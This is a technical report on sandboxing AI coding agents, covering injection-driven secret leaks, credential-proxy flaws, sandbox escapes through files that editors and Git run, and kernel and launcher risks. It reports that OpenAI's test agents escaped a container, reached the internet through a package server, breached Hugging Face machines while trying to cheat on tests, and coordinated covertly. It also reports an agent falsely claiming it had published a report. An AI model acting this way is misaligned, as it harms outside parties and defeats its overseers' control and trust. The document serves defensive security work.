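Attackers already use services that developers trust. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes the s1ngularity campaign, in which a tampered npm package searched developers' machines for secrets, partly by having coding agents it found there do the searching. The script then used the victims' GitHub logins to upload what it found to public repositories in their accounts, according to @IT's *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策*. These agents ran without a sandbox. A file policy would have hidden most of the secrets from them, but a network policy that allowed GitHub would not have stopped the upload.

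Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested this problem with an agent that did small jobs in a code repository. Some jobs included sending a status report to an approved service. In the attack tasks, a README, script or other text gave the agent an extra instruction, such as to send a secret or change a protected file. The agent was allowed to read the secret, a dummy value in a settings file, because real agents often need to read such files. Two local web servers stood in for the approved service and an unapproved one. Singh and Srinivasa checked what had arrived at the servers and which files had changed, instead of relying on the defences' own logs.

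The study compared five arrangements. A guard checked each proposed tool call, including the destination of a web request but not its content. A sandbox cut off the network and made the protected files read-only. Two arrangements combined the guard and the sandbox. In both, the harness sent approved requests from outside the sandbox, and one also searched each request for complete lines from the secret file.

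Each task ran twice under each arrangement, for 110 runs in the first set and 300 in the second:

| Defence | Harmful attack runs, first set (of 14) | Legitimate runs completed, first set (of 8) | Harmful attack runs, second set (of 36) | Legitimate runs completed, second set (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Guard | 2 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Guard and sandbox; harness sends approved requests | 2 | 8 | 4 | 24 |
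| The same, with the search for secret lines | 0 | 8 | 2 | 24 |

Under the sandbox, the legitimate runs that had to upload something failed, and the rest succeeded. When the harness sent the uploads, all of them succeeded, but so did the attacks that added the secret to a request for the approved service. The harness itself sent the secret, so nothing had escaped from the sandbox. Singh and Srinivasa conclude that approving a destination does not amount to approving the data sent there.

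In the first set, the agent finished its legitimate task in all 70 attack runs, including the 11 in which it also did harm, so a user might not have noticed the harm.

The search for secret lines stopped the leaks in the first set but missed two in the second, where the agent sent the secret value without the rest of its line. It also failed in a separate study of 72 runs, where the agent sent the secret in encoded form. Singh and Srinivasa's own detector missed three of these encoded leaks, which they found only by decoding the messages afterwards. A filter that looks for known secrets has the same weakness as any denylist, because the same secret can take many forms.

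Two stricter rules had no observed leaks. One blocked all web requests and shell commands once the agent had read the secret file, which also prevented the legitimate upload. The other allowed only a fixed public message. Its first version also rejected the harmless uploads, because the agent had written a line break in a form the rule didn't accept. After each rejection, the agent told the user that it had published the report. A version that allowed for such differences let both harmless uploads through and blocked both attacks, but this test had only four runs and one permissible message. A harness could use such a rule for a status report with a fixed format, but not for source code that the agent pushes to GitHub.

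The experiments used one small local model and handwritten attacks that didn't adapt to the defences. About half of the attacks in the first set and two thirds in the second did no harm without any defence, so the sandbox's zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. Singh and Srinivasa also built the part of the harness that sent the requests, and a commercial product might check more. But a few leaks are enough to show that a request to an approved destination can still be unsafe, and a further 80 runs with the guard SafeAgents and the sandbox OpenShell produced the same kind of leak.

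For the web shop, hiding the real `.env` file, as the Firejail profile does, is more reliable than trying to recognise its tokens in outgoing traffic. The source code can still leak, since the agent has to read it.

### A package service with wider reach than the sandbox

A service that the sandbox is allowed to use may also be able to reach places that the sandbox can't. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the open internet from a closed test environment through a service that OpenAI had provided for installing software.

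The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure what the models could do. Each agent worked in its own container without direct internet access. It installed packages through Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran on its internal network so that containers wouldn't have to contact public package registries themselves.

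Artifactory, a service the agents were permitted to use, had its own connection to the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in it and used them to make the server send requests for them. One agent had escaped its container and gained full control of the surrounding virtual machine, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it from connecting to the internet from there, so it went through Artifactory instead.

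The agents then found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally published. They used these tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the company's production machines and download four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat on their test tasks.

Artifactory also connected the sandboxes to each other. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents used the server as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Posting a message required only the minimal permissions that an agent needed to install packages. As METR understands it, Artifactory isn't designed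 to prevent its users from communicating, so this part of the incident didn't depend on a software flaw. OpenAI had given all the sandboxes access to the same writable server.

Warning signs appeared in May, when agents began leaving each other notes in Artifactory. Later that month, some used it to reach the internet. In late June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed a login that many agents had shared and blocked the flaws it knew about. But the route itself remained, and the day after tests resumed on July 7, agents reached the internet again through another flaw.

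The two accounts agree on the main events, but METR didn't check OpenAI's report. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on July 7 to 13, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The details of OpenAI's network and of the earlier warnings therefore come mainly from the company's own account.

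*A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), a blog post by GitLab, which sells development tools, points out that people usually judge an allowlist entry by the data that could leave through it. They should also ask what the agent could reach if it took over the service. For the web shop, the service might be a company package server that can also reach the customer database. An agent would need a flaw in the server to use that connection, and the models in the incident were unusually good at finding flaws. But a server that can fetch only approved packages would give any attacker much less access.

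OpenAI later removed Artifactory from this environment. It now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet even indirectly, through another service.

Hugging Face was an outsider with no control over the sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper about a sandbox for Macs, distinguishes two boundaries. The one between the sandbox and the developer's machine protects the machine, while the one between the sandbox and the network protects both the data inside the sandbox and other people's systems. Even if a developer puts nothing valuable in the sandbox, an agent with open network access can attack somebody else from it.

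### Keeping the credential outside

Some commands need a credential. To push a commit to GitHub, for example, the agent has to prove that it acts for the developer. The simplest method is to put a token in an environment variable or a file, where every command in the sandbox can read it. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) calls this the least secure option. A program can instead prove its identity and receive a token that expires quickly, but many services don't support that.

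Credential injection keeps the secret out of the sandbox. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that programs in Docker Sandboxes get a meaningless placeholder instead of the real key. When the agent sends a request to its model provider, a proxy on the developer's machine intercepts it, inserts the matching key and forwards the request. A command that searches the whole sandbox will find only the placeholder. The proxy has to decrypt encrypted requests before it can insert the key, as it would to inspect them.

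A program that can't read a key may still be able to use it. If the proxy's rules don't distinguish between reading a branch and deleting it, the proxy adds the developer's GitHub token to both requests. Commands in Docker Sandboxes can likewise use the developer's SSH keys through the SSH agent, @IT reports. The web shop's Firejail profile prevents this by hiding the agent's socket, but that also blocks legitimate pushes that need the key.

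The hosted version of Claude Code also limits what the credential can do. Inside the sandbox, Git has only a restricted credential for a proxy that Anthropic runs. The proxy can interpret Git operations, so it checks each one, including whether it pushes only to the configured branch, and adds the real GitHub token only if the check succeeds. This would stop the agent from deleting other branches, but it wouldn't detect a secret inside a commit on the permitted branch.

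Injection also has to keep credentials from entering the sandbox. Daytona (2026), a company that hosts sandboxes for agents, disclosed that requests sent into some of its sandboxes had carried the credential of the account that launched the sandbox. Anyone who stole it could have reached the organisation's other sandboxes. Daytona's proxy now removes the credential before forwarding the request.

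### An approval that outlived its destination

A proxy that injects a credential needs information about where the credential may go. In Docker Sandboxes, part of that information comes from a kit, a package of settings for a particular agent. According to Docker, supplying a key and approving its use are separate steps, and the approval records the domains to which a kit may send the key.

The proxy recorded those domains but didn't enforce them on later runs. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report, the proxy checked only whether the developer had approved the service, such as OpenAI or GitHub. If an update to the kit named a different destination, the proxy would send the real key there without asking again. A GitHub token that the developer had approved for GitHub could therefore go to any domain named in the kit.

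Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw, which affected 13 services. It was present from version 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. PCQuest reports that the demonstration used a test key and that the published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. An attacker would also have needed to control a kit that the developer had already installed.

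A microVM isolates an agent more strongly than Firejail does, but that made no difference here because the process that leaked the key was outside the virtual machine and was supposed to have the key. The new version sends a key only to destinations the developer has approved for that key, and treats an approval without a destination as missing.

The logs wouldn't have helped much either, because they recorded that the proxy had allowed a connection but not that it had added a key. Daytona similarly notes that misuse of its exposed credential would have looked like ordinary activity in its logs. A useful log would record which credential the proxy used, the destination and the operation.

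### Limiting what a stolen credential can do

A developer can revoke a leaked key, but strangers may use it first. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 Docker images containing decoy keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the first round of 100 images, strangers first used the AWS keys after a median of 51 seconds and had used all of them within 15 minutes.

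Attackers search public packages systematically, so a key that leaks through an agent might take longer to reach someone who uses it. But the experiment also tested restricted permissions, a defence that doesn't depend on speed. Nobody ran a model with any of the restricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys in the second round, whereas unrestricted keys lost their whole balance. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis infer that the attackers checked each key's permissions and ignored the restricted keys.

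The developer can restrict her agent's credentials in the same way. A GitHub token that works only for the web shop's repository can't expose her other projects, and a read-only token can't delete a branch. These limits still apply if the sandbox fails or the proxy sends the token to the wrong place, because GitHub enforces them on its own servers.

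## Files that programs outside the sandbox use later

The web shop's Firejail profile cuts off the network and hides the SSH key, but `shop` is still the developer's real project directory. She opens it in her editor, runs Git in it and starts its scripts from her own terminal. These programs run outside the sandbox with all her permissions, and many execute code from the project. An editor may run a list of tasks when she opens a folder, and its Python extension may start an interpreter from that folder. When she commits, Git runs hooks, which are programs in the `.git` directory.

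A sandboxed command can change all of these files without breaking a rule in the profile, as it can a build script that she later runs herself. The changed code runs when she next opens the folder or commits, perhaps days after the sandbox closes. Techzine reports that a sandbox protects the machine only if all the software outside it also treats the files as untrusted.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways to get past the restrictions of four coding tools: Codex, Gemini CLI, Google's Antigravity and the AI code editor Cursor. In four of them, the agent wrote a workspace file that made the editor or one of its extensions run code. The other three involved Docker's control socket, a rule that treated a Git command as safe because of its name, and a Seatbelt profile that allowed anything it didn't list.

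The three work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that monitors such handoffs, but the vendors confirmed most of the findings. The flaws in Cursor and Codex are now fixed. Google accepted both reports about Antigravity but lowered their severity, because the attacks work only if the developer trusts a malicious repository. Google didn't patch the flaws, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Developers often open other people's repositories, so Google's condition isn't very reassuring.

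The program outside the sandbox can also be the harness. Codex runs Git at startup to check the state of the repository, and Li found that the repository's settings could make Git start another program outside the sandbox, even in a workspace that Codex was only supposed to read. This happened before the model's first turn, so a malicious repository could do it without any action by the agent.

### Names and objects

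Rules about project files are hard to write because a rule contains a name, but the harm depends on what the name refers to. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, traces many published attacks on coding agents to this mismatch. In these attacks, a check approves a name, such as a path, and a later step uses the name to find an object, such as a file, that the check did not cover.

A symbolic link is a file that redirects programs to another path. If `notes.txt` in the workspace is a symbolic link to `.env`, a harness that only compares path names with a list of secrets will let the agent read the tokens. This doesn't work against Seatbelt, which applies its rules to the file the link points to. But Seatbelt's path rules can miss a hard link, which gives the same file a second name.

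Sandbox rules often protect project configuration by directory name. A rule may protect `.git`, but Git recognises a repository by the files inside it, whatever the directory is called. One flaw in Cursor arose because its rules protected only the usual name and Git accepted another. Editors recognise Python environments in a similar way.

A person's approval has the same weakness. In the GhostApproval case, the approval box showed the name of a link, but the agent changed the file that the link pointed to. An accurate description can also go out of date. Suppose the developer approves a commit that corrects a typo. If her approval covers only the command, the agent can add another file to the commit before running the command.

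### Seventy-four attacks

Commey built a system for macOS in which a separate broker program finds the object behind each request before deciding whether to allow it. To compare it with simpler defences, Commey scripted 74 attacks and scored them by their real effects, such as a secret arriving at a server or a file changing outside the workspace. For attacks that left files for other programs to use, the test ran Git or the planted interpreter outside the sandbox, as the developer would. For editor tasks and agent hooks, it checked only whether the harmful file was in place.

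One simpler defence was a tool allowlist that checked path names, Git subcommands and network hosts. Another added a sandbox around every program the agent started. This sandbox blocked the network and, like those in current products, allowed broad read access but limited writing to the workspace and a temporary directory.

| Kind of attack | Attacks | Succeeded against the allowlist | Succeeded against allowlist and sandbox | Succeeded against the broker (held for review) |
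|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or changing files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 (5) |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 (2) |
| Leaving files for programs outside | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 (5) |
| Network requests | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 (1) |
| Forging or replaying requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 (0) |
| Misusing approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 (0) |
| Bypassing the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 (1) |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 (14) |

The sandbox stopped ten attacks that had got past the allowlist, but it stopped none of the eight that left a file for a program outside the sandbox to use later. Of the 12 program attacks that still worked, most read a secret, because the sandbox let programs read the whole disk. The file and network attacks mostly succeeded through the agent's own tools, which ran outside the sandbox.

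The last three kinds of attack make deployed agents look less secure than they are. The simpler defences had no signed requests or approval step, so they were bound to fail the 11 tests that involve them. The ten attacks that bypass the broker assume that the attacker controls the agent program itself, whereas a prompt injection normally controls only what the model writes. Without these 21 attacks, the sandbox still failed to stop 35 of 53. Current products also protect some project files that Commey's imitation left writable, so a few of the eight handoffs might fail against those products.

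Ten of the attacks are modeled on incidents that other people had discovered, so they are somewhat better evidence than the rest. All ten got past the allowlist, and six still worked with the sandbox in place. The broker blocked seven and held the other three for review.

### How the broker finds the object

In Commey's system, a kernel sandbox cuts the agent off from project files, other programs and the network, and leaves it one socket to the broker. The agent can read its workspace only through the broker.

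Suppose `notes.txt` is a link to `.env`, and the agent asks to read `notes.txt`. The broker follows the link to `.env`, as the kernel would, records the file's identity number in the file system, and compares the real path with its rules, ignoring capitalization. The rules require approval for `.env`, so the broker holds the request and shows the developer that the agent is asking for `.env`. If she approves, the agent sends the request again and the broker follows the link again. It then opens the real path one directory at a time, refusing any link on the way, and checks that the file's identity number hasn't changed.

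The approval works once, expires after ten minutes, and covers only that request and that object. For a commit, it covers only the changes already staged, so adding another file invalidates it.

The broker runs a Python script in a Seatbelt sandbox generated from the same rules, instead of checking each file the script opens. The sandbox blocks everything that would otherwise need approval.

Two attacks still succeeded by sending a disguised secret to an approved server, the same kind of leak that Singh and Srinivasa found. The 14 attacks held for approval did no harm because nobody approved them. When Commey removed the approval step, 18 more attacks succeeded, more than after any other single change. Much of the protection therefore depends on the reviewer, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. A prompt that names the real file should help, but Commey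 didn't test it on people.

Commey also found eight flaws in the system itself, seven of them mismatches between names and the objects they referred to. In one, the developer approved reading a test certificate through a link, and the agent could then point the link at `.env` and reuse the approval to read that file. The final version fixes all eight, but Commey writes that extending the tests kept revealing new aliases, so a few more probably remain.

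The broker completed 43 of 46 harmless operations, with eight approval prompts, and four of seven longer workflows. The failures included a build that starts other programs and the creation of a Python environment. The broker doesn't let programs start other programs, partly because a leftover process could swap a file after it is checked but before it is used. This restriction would be a serious problem for the web shop, since `npm test` starts the test runner as a separate process. Speed matters less, since a request that does nothing takes 4 milliseconds and the programs Commey measured took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with the broker.

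One person designed the broker, the attacks and the imitation of deployed products, and tested them on one Mac with a small Python project and no real agent. The experiment shows convincingly that a command sandbox leaves handoffs open to attack, but it provides little evidence of how often attackers use them. The broker has no Linux version yet, and building one would be complicated because Landlock has trouble with exceptions inside a writable directory.

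### Write-protected configuration

A simpler remedy is to make the most dangerous project files read-only. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox protects the agent's own configuration, Git's hooks and settings, and editor directories such as `.vscode`. Users can't exempt one of these paths without turning off file isolation. Zed protects Git's metadata even when the user approves unrestricted writing. An example profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* also protects `.devcontainer`, whose files configure a development container.

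`.git` is sometimes a file that points to a repository elsewhere. Bolin noted this in the message for the change that first made `.git` read-only in Codex on Macs, but left that case for later. Codex now also protects the location the file points to, according to *Codex CLI Split Permissions* (Vaughan, 2026).

The developer can make `.git` and `.vscode` read-only in her Firejail profile. A read-only mount needs an existing path, so she should create the `.vscode` directory first if it doesn't exist. On Linux, Claude Code solves this by putting an empty read-only file in place of a missing one while a command runs. If something kills the session before it cleans up, the leftover files may prevent Claude Code from saving the user's permission choices.

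A read-only `.git` also prevents the agent from committing its work. Claude Code avoids this by protecting only Git's hooks and settings, but `git merge` and `git checkout` still fail if they need to replace a protected file. Claude may then offer to repeat the command outside the sandbox, but it is safer for the developer to check what the command would change and then run it herself.

Commey's list of protected files identifies a Python environment or a Git repository by the file that makes it one, so renaming the directory doesn't help an attacker. But the list is a denylist, so tools that rely on other files aren't covered until somebody adds rules for them. No list can protect `package.json` or the tests from an agent whose job is to edit them, and Commey concedes that only a review of the change can catch harmful code there.

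### Reviewing a copy before merging

Docker's *Workspace trust* advises users to treat files from its sandboxes like a pull request from an untrusted contributor and to review them before running anything. But by default, the agent's changes appear on the developer's machine immediately. If her editor has the folder open, an extension may run a changed file before she reviews it. Docker's option to put the agent on its own branch doesn't prevent this, because the agent can still write to the whole repository.

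A review can also miss files. Docker warns that `git diff`, Git's usual list of changes, doesn't include the hooks inside `.git`. `git diff` also leaves out files that the project tells Git to ignore. In the web shop, these would normally include `node_modules`, the directory of installed packages. `npm test` runs code from that directory.

The harness's record may be incomplete too. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the shell tool's description says that the harness doesn't track files changed by shell commands and recommends `git status`. But if the agent could change Git's settings, running `git status` might start the attacker's program, and several of Commey's attacks worked this way. Git's settings therefore need protection even if somebody reviews every change.

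The agent can work more safely on a copy of the project. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents Ark, a research prototype that copies the project to a temporary directory and applies a patch only after the user agrees. In *Steerability via constraints*, Winninger (2026) gives the agent read-only access to the real repository. The agent clones it inside the sandbox and works on the clone. The developer fetches the agent's branches at the end of the day and decides which to merge.

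A Git fetch copies commits but not hooks, local settings or ignored files, so changes to those never reach the developer's project. Sandlock's copy-on-write workspace also lets her inspect changes before they reach her project, but it doesn't exclude these files automatically.

Using a clone is less convenient for the developer. It contains only committed files, so the agent can't see her unfinished work and has to install the packages again. She can't watch the agent's edits appear in her own editor, and if they have both changed the same lines, she has to resolve the conflict.

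Having the agent work on a separate copy protects the original files only if the review catches harmful changes before they are merged. Winninger had a small language model search about 500 lines of Python for 11 planted backdoors. It found six in ordinary code, and ten when the code followed strict conventions and the model received extracts from its documentation. This suggests that a reviewer can miss many backdoors even in a program far shorter than the day's work a developer might merge from an agent, and that clearer code may help. But the test was tiny, and an earlier review procedure gave the opposite result.

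### Confining the editor too

The developer could instead move her editor, terminal and Git into the same container or virtual machine as the agent. A planted editor task would then run with no more access than the agent had. Cohen and colleagues recommend running an editor's helper programs under the agent's policy where possible. Anthropic suggests running Claude Code's hooks and tool servers in a development container with a firewall.

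This works as long as she uses the project only inside the container. If she runs `npm test` once from her ordinary terminal, the changed code again runs with all her permissions. She also needs credentials to push her work. If she puts a GitHub token in the container, planted code can use it too. If she pushes from outside the container, Git has to read the agent's repository there.

The boundary around the developer's editor also doesn't apply to other machines. Many projects have a build server that tests and publishes each change, following instructions in the repository. Docker lists these instructions among the files to review because they run as soon as somebody pushes them. The build server may hold the keys for publishing the web shop, so the developer has to check changes to its instructions before she pushes.

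## The shared kernel and the privileged launcher

Even if the developer's Firejail profile is correct, it can fail because the kernel and the launcher that enforce it have flaws.

### One kernel behind every rule

The same kernel enforces Firejail's mount namespace, its seccomp filter and ordinary file permission checks, so they are not separate barriers. The kernel records in its own memory which user each process runs as and which namespaces the process belongs to. A command that exploits a flaw to change that memory can give itself administrator rights and the host's view of the file system. Adding Landlock rules wouldn't help, because the kernel stores them in the same memory.

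A smaller flaw may disable only one restriction. According to the Firejail manual, a bug in `ptrace`, the system call that debuggers use, let programs bypass the seccomp filter completely on kernels before Linux 4.8. Firejail's option to allow debugging inside a sandbox is therefore available only on newer kernels.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) report in *AI Code Sandboxes* that about 3,500 Linux kernel vulnerabilities were published in the two years to May 2026. That number overstates the danger to the web shop, because many of the vulnerabilities are in drivers and features that a test run can't reach. But an attacker needs only one reachable vulnerability, and a fix doesn't protect the developer until she installs it.

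A system-call filter prevents a program from reaching the kernel code behind the blocked calls, but filters vary widely in how much they block. Docker's default filter blocks 44 of more than 300 calls, while Firecracker, a program that runs microVMs, restricts itself to 55. Firecracker needs so few because it does one job, whereas a shell may have to start any program the developer has installed.

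A filter doesn't make the remaining code any safer, and it can become outdated. Some older filters didn't cover `clone3`, a newer call for creating processes.

### Firejail's administrator rights

Firejail is a setuid-root program, so a bug in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine, whereas a bug in an ordinary program usually gives an attacker no more than the rights of the user who started it.

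Firejail has a feature that lets users start a program inside a sandbox that is already running. According to *CVE-2022-31214*, an entry in Debian's security tracker, this feature in Firejail 0.9.68 could accept a fake sandbox as real, and an attacker with an account on the machine could use this to become administrator. openSUSE (2022), another Linux distribution, credits Matthias Gerstner and Birk Blechschmidt, who reported the flaw independently and each supplied working exploit code. Version 0.9.70 fixed the flaw.

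A command under the web shop's profile couldn't have used this flaw directly, because `nonewprivs` prevents a second copy of Firejail started inside the sandbox from getting administrator rights. The danger comes from code outside the sandbox, such as a hook, a tool server or a build script that the developer runs from her own terminal. That code can already read her SSH key, so administrator rights would add relatively little to the damage on her own laptop. On a server that she shares with colleagues, however, they would expose everyone's files.

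Debian's *Information on source package firejail* lists two other flaws in Firejail versions up to 0.9.62. Firejail didn't always honour the `--` that marks the end of its options, and it mishandled characters with a special meaning in the shell. Both flaws matter to a harness because the model writes the text after the `--`. Before version 0.9.60, programs inside the sandbox could also write to its seccomp filters.

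In March 2026, CVE-2022-31214 was still the newest Firejail vulnerability on Debian's list. It is encouraging that nearly four years had passed without another, but this may also mean that few people were looking. The list predates version 0.9.80 and its change to profile paths.

### The case for a smaller launcher

Some Linux distributions have questioned whether Firejail is worth the risk. In *community/firejail*, a request to drop the package from Alpine Linux 3.14, a contributor argued that any escape from such a sandbox could lead directly to administrator rights, and cited Firejail's many past vulnerabilities and reports of broken default profiles. Whonix, a privacy-focused distribution, stopped installing Firejail by default. It hadn't enabled any Firejail profiles, so the program added attack surface without benefiting users.

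The Alpine argument is slightly overstated, because a command that escapes through a gap in the profile still has only the developer's rights and needs a flaw in Firejail or the kernel to gain administrator rights. The Whonix argument is harder to answer, because a setuid-root program adds risk to every machine it is installed on, even if nobody uses it.

bubblewrap's developers wanted to keep the privileged part small. The README of bubblewrap describes Firejail as a setuid tool combined with many features for desktop programs, such as support for the PulseAudio sound system. bubblewrap leaves those features to other programs, which run after it has given up its privileges, according to DesdeLinux's *bubblewrap a tool for creating applications in sandboxed environments*. Debian counts about 4,500 lines of C in bubblewrap 0.11.0, which one person could realistically read. An agent's test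 run has no use for sound or a display, so the developer would be trusting Firejail's desktop code for nothing.

The Firejail project warns in its manual that a bug could give a malicious or compromised account administrator rights. It calls the design a tradeoff between security and usability, and recommends that only trusted users run Firejail. Administrators can restrict who may start it and can switch off individual features in a configuration file. Since version 0.9.70, a distribution can also build Firejail without support for users' own profiles.

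Restricting which users can start Firejail protects a shared server from its other accounts, but it does little against an agent. The agent runs under the developer's account, so if the developer can start Firejail, so can any program the agent starts outside the sandbox.

bubblewrap no longer has a privileged version at all. In April 2026, McVittie (2026), in *bubblewrap CVE-2026-41163*, announced a flaw that let a local user misuse bubblewrap's administrator rights, but only where somebody had installed it as a setuid-root program. Two earlier flaws, from 2016 and 2020, had the same condition. Version 0.12.0, released in August, dropped support for setuid installation because the maintainers no longer considered it worth the risk.

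When bubblewrap runs without special rights, a flaw in it can't make anyone administrator, but it can still weaken a sandbox. McVittie (2026), in *bubblewrap 0.12.0 fixes writes outside sandbox*, describes one that affected all earlier versions. While bubblewrap was preparing a sandbox from untrusted files, a symbolic link among them could make it create a file on the host with the rights of the user who started bubblewrap. Programs already running in the sandbox couldn't use the flaw to escape.

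Coding agents may be more exposed to this kind of flaw than most programs, because a harness that wraps every command prepares a new sandbox each time, often from a workspace that earlier commands have changed. If the harness has bubblewrap create files or directories in that workspace, the developer should use version 0.12.0 or a patched package. As of September 2026, Debian had fixed what appears to be the same flaw in Debian 13 but had decided not to fix it in Debian 12.

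### Who may create a user namespace

bubblewrap can do without administrator rights because the kernel lets ordinary users create user namespaces. A process in a new user namespace has some of an administrator's powers, but only over that namespace and the others it creates from there. It can, for instance, mount certain file systems or configure a private network without affecting the rest of the machine.

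To use those powers, the process has to call kernel code that was once open only to administrators. Bugs in that code were of little use to attackers because anyone who could reach it already controlled the machine. User namespaces let any program reach it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov list user namespaces among 14 kernel features that attackers have used to gain privileges or escape from containers, and cite three vulnerabilities from 2022 to 2024.

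Debian up to version 10 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux up to version 7 therefore didn't let ordinary users create user namespaces, and installed bubblewrap as a setuid-root program. Both distributions have since changed this policy. Arch Linux still offers a hardened kernel and, at least until April 2026, had a setuid version of bubblewrap for it. Bubblewrap 0.12.0 and later don't work for ordinary users who are barred from creating user namespaces. Firejail still works for them because it creates its namespaces with its own administrator rights.

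Users must therefore either trust Firejail's privileged code or open more of the kernel to ordinary programs. Exempting only `bwrap` from Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces is a compromise. For an agent on a developer's machine, this compromise seems better than Firejail, as long as commands inside the sandbox can't create further namespaces. Firejail has the `restrict-namespaces` option to prevent that, while bubblewrap users have to set up the restriction themselves. Landlock needs neither a privileged launcher nor user namespaces.

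### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

Like a Firejail sandbox, a container runs on the host's kernel and relies on many of the same kernel features. A separate program, the container runtime, sets up the container and can also have flaws. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) gives the example of a 2024 flaw in runc, a widely used runtime. Because of the flaw, runc could leave a host directory open, and a container could use that directory to reach the host's file system.

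gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the command and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that handles most of the command's system calls itself. A seccomp filter limits it to 84 kinds of calls to the host's kernel.

A virtual machine runs a complete guest kernel on virtual hardware. A host program called the virtual machine monitor provides the disks, network cards and other devices. A microVM has a small guest kernel and few devices, so it starts faster than a full virtual machine and gives an attacker less code to exploit.

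| Isolation | What an attacker has to defeat | Start-up | Convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firejail or bubblewrap | The host's kernel or the launcher | Fast enough to start for every command | Uses the developer's installed tools and existing files |
| Container | The host's kernel or the container runtime | About a quarter of a second for Docker in Wang and Zheng's test | Needs an image that contains the project's tools |
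| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, then the host's kernel through a limited set of calls | Has to start gVisor's kernel as well as the container | Runs container images, but some system calls don't work |
| MicroVM | The virtual machine monitor or the host's support for virtualization | Has to boot a small kernel | Needs its own tools and logins, and a way to share files |
| Full virtual machine | The same, usually with more virtual devices to attack | Has to boot a whole operating system | Can run a full desktop, but uses more memory and needs its own updates |

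The guest kernel may do little to stop an attacker, because some products run commands as administrator inside the virtual machine. Prasakis assumes an attacker fully controls the virtual machine and relies on the virtual machine monitor to protect the host. Amazon runs its customers' code in Firecracker microVMs, which is some evidence that the approach works against hostile programs.

Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but doesn't rank Seatbelt against microVMs. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel but also enforces a detailed policy there, so the comparison depends on what the attacker is trying to do. If the web shop's developer mainly worries about mistakes, a tight policy on the shared kernel may protect her better than a virtual machine that contains her whole home directory.

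A developer who uses one microVM for a whole session waits for it to start only once, but the inconvenience of working in it lasts longer. In Prasakis's informal survey, users complained about sharing files with the sandbox and having to set up their shell, tools and logins again.

### Five sandbox engines compared

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products for running AI-generated code. E2B, microsandbox and Arrakis use microVMs, gVisor uses its own kernel, and Daytona uses runc containers. The researchers installed all five with default settings on the same kind of Linux server and ran small test programs inside them. They also examined the source code and public vulnerability records of the engines that provide the isolation.

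They used six measures:

| Product and engine | Risky kernel features within reach (of 14) | Details of the host revealed (of 28) | Extra protections users can't add (of 6) | Engine vulnerabilities in two years (those that could allow an escape) | Engine version | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, Firecracker | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 (2) | Unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted | None |
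| microsandbox, libkrun | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Current | None |
| Arrakis, Cloud Hypervisor | 12 | 1 | 0 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for at least 471 days | Partial |
| gVisor | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 (0) | Current | Continuous |
| Daytona, runc | 11 | 10 | 5 | 4 (4) | Current | Partial |

Fuzzing tests a program with huge numbers of unusual inputs to find bugs. The extra protections include seccomp filters and limits on the number of processes.

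microsandbox and Daytona both have 11 risky features within reach, but the consequences differ. An attacker who exploits one in microsandbox normally gains control of the guest kernel and still has to get out of the virtual machine. In Daytona, the attacker gains control of the host's kernel.

Firecracker shows the limits of a system-call filter. It has the strictest filter of the five, yet both of its recent vulnerabilities could affect the host. One was in the code for a virtual device. The other was in the program that sets up the virtual machine. That program could follow a symbolic link and overwrite a host file, much as bubblewrap could create one. Neither vulnerability came with a demonstrated takeover of the host.

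For someone choosing a product, its update policy may matter as much as the kind of engine. Arrakis uses a strong engine, Cloud Hypervisor, but had missed the fixes for both of that engine's recent vulnerabilities, including the one that could allow an escape. Daytona had the weakest isolation but included all the recent fixes for runc.

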